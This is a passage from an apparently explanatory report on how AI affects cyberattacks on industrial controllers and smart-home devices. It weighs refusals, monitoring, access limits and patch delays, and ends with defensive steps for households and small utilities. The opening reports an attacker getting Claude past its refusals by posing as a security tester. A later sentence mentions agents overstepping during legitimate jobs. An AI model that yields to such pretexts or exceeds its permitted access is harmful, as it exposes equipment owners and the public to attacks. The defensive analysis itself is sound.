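The Monterrey intrusion is discouraging evidence about refusals, because the attacker overcame Claude's objections by posing as a security tester. Anthropic banned the accounts only after the campaign had done its damage. But refusals can stop people who give up easily, and those people don't appear in case reports.

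Refusals and monitoring are more effective together. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 50 wordings has a 92% chance that at least one will work. If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 23%. The attacker can open new accounts, so the benefit depends on how hard that is.

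Restricting access should work better than refusals for the most dangerous abilities, because the company checks who the user is before deciding whether to trust a request. AISI tested the models that solved Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off, so its results describe what someone with unrestricted access could do. But restrictions also slow down honest defenders. A small waterworks or a maker of cheap thermostats is less likely than a bank to pass vetting, although it may need the help more.

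#### How long the safeguards can help

People can run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. In July 2026, AISI put the best of these models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A closed model first completed AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, in May 2026. If the same gap applied to industrial attacks, an open-weight model could have matched that result between September and December 2026.

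The gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider for industrial equipment, since open-weight models did much worse when Frenos asked both kinds to plan attacks. Running a large open-weight model also takes expensive hardware, though an attacker can rent it.

Safeguards therefore mostly give defenders more time. A delay of four to seven months helps a cloud company that can fix its servers in a week, but does little for the owner of a freezer controller whose maker stopped supporting it in 2016. Even seven months is only about 4% of a 15-year service life. The delay helps industrial sites only if owners use it to take equipment offline or put it behind a gateway, which is much faster than replacing it.

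Misuse safeguards are also designed to stop people with bad intentions. When an agent oversteps while doing a legitimate job, there is no harmful request for it to refuse. Limiting what the agent can access is more useful in that case, and it works with any model, open or closed.

### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

There is a good argument that AI will help defenders more than attackers. A maker can run an AI tool on its own source code before a product goes on sale, and one fix can protect every customer. An attacker usually has only the finished software and has to find a flaw that the maker's own tools missed. If a product has a limited number of serious flaws, makers could eventually find most of them.

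Fixes protect equipment only once they reach it, and the known cases suggest that the time this takes varies widely. DJI says it fixed the flaw in its servers about two weeks after discovering it, and its customers did not have to do anything. For the Danfoss controllers, a fix existed in August, but some supported controllers reportedly still lacked updates in October. Other controllers in the same attack had gone without support for five or ten years. Three cases are too few to establish an average, but they suggest that the main difference is who installs the fix.

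When a maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn how to exploit equipment that doesn't have it yet. That equipment is in danger from the day the attackers work out how until the day its owner installs the fix.

| | Office computer, updated after 14 days | Plant controller, updated after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers need 30 days | No danger | 150 days of danger |
| Attackers with AI need 1 day | 13 days | 179 days |

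AI greatly increases the danger to the office computer, which used to be safe, but it lengthens the plant's period of danger by only about a fifth, because the plant was already slow to install fixes. Writing fixes faster doesn't help the plant much for the same reason. If attackers already know about a flaw and AI cuts the time to write a fix from 30 days to one, the office computer's exposure falls from 44 days to 15, but the plant controller's falls only from 210 days to 181, nearly all of which is the owner's delay in installing the fix.

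Owners have good reasons to delay updates. The agencies' advisory tells them to test each update before they install it, because a faulty update can stop a pump, just as an attacker can. AI might speed up this testing if the plant has an accurate simulation or a spare controller, but owners would still have to wait for the next planned shutdown to install the update.

AI mainly helps attackers when equipment is unsupported. If an AI tool finds a new flaw in a controller that no longer receives updates, the controller's manufacturer may never fix it, so publishing the flaw protects only owners who respond by disconnecting the controller.

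Patching every software flaw would still leave attackers many other ways in. Such flaws were the most common starting point for the intrusions that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of them, according to the Hindustan Times article. The investigations cover organisations in general, so the share for industrial equipment may differ.

AI probably helps defenders more in new products and cloud services, where the maker controls the updates, and attackers more in old equipment that owners have to update themselves. Much of the equipment that can do physical harm is of this older kind, and will be for at least the next decade. AI could still help its owners without updates, by finding exposed controllers and spotting settings that leave them open to changes.

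### What a household can do

Nobody has measured these steps against one another, so the order is a judgement based on the attacks and experiments so far.

1. **Limit what remote control can do.** Leave door locks, cookers and heaters unconnected if there is no real need to operate them from a phone. Turn the water heater down and fit mixing valves at the taps. This protects against a stolen account, a hijacked assistant and a clumsy agent alike.
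2. **Protect the accounts.** Use a different password for each device maker's account and for the email address that can reset it, and turn on a second login step. For most of the devices in the Dutch study, the account was the only password that owners could find anyway.
3. **Choose devices that update themselves.** Check how long the maker promises updates, and disconnect the device from the internet when they end. Many appliances still work without a connection.
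4. **Make the assistant ask first.** Require confirmation before it unlocks, opens or heats anything.

These steps do little against a partner who shares the account. Someone facing this should speak to a specialist support service before removing the partner's access, because the partner may notice and retaliate.

### What a small utility can do

1. **Take every controller off the public internet.** Ask contractors which connections they have installed, since the owner may not know about them. If staff need remote access, put it behind a VPN with a second login step. The largest known attacks depended on equipment that anyone could reach.
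2. **Fit separate limits and alarms.** A float switch or pressure cut-off with its own wiring still works after an intruder has changed the controller. It also protects against accidents, which makes the cost easier to justify.
3. **Practise running the plant by hand.** Keep copies of the controllers' programs offline, and try restoring one. A utility that can do both has less to lose from an attack that gets through.
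4. **Replace default passwords and lock controllers against changes.** This costs little, but it has to come after the first step, because a flaw in an exposed controller may let an attacker bypass the password.
5. **Separate the control network from the office.** Use a one-way link where the office only needs readings.
6. **Install updates at planned shutdowns and monitor the network.** Both are worth doing. They rank last because updates arrive slowly in a plant, and an alert at 2 a.m. achieves nothing if nobody is awake to read it.
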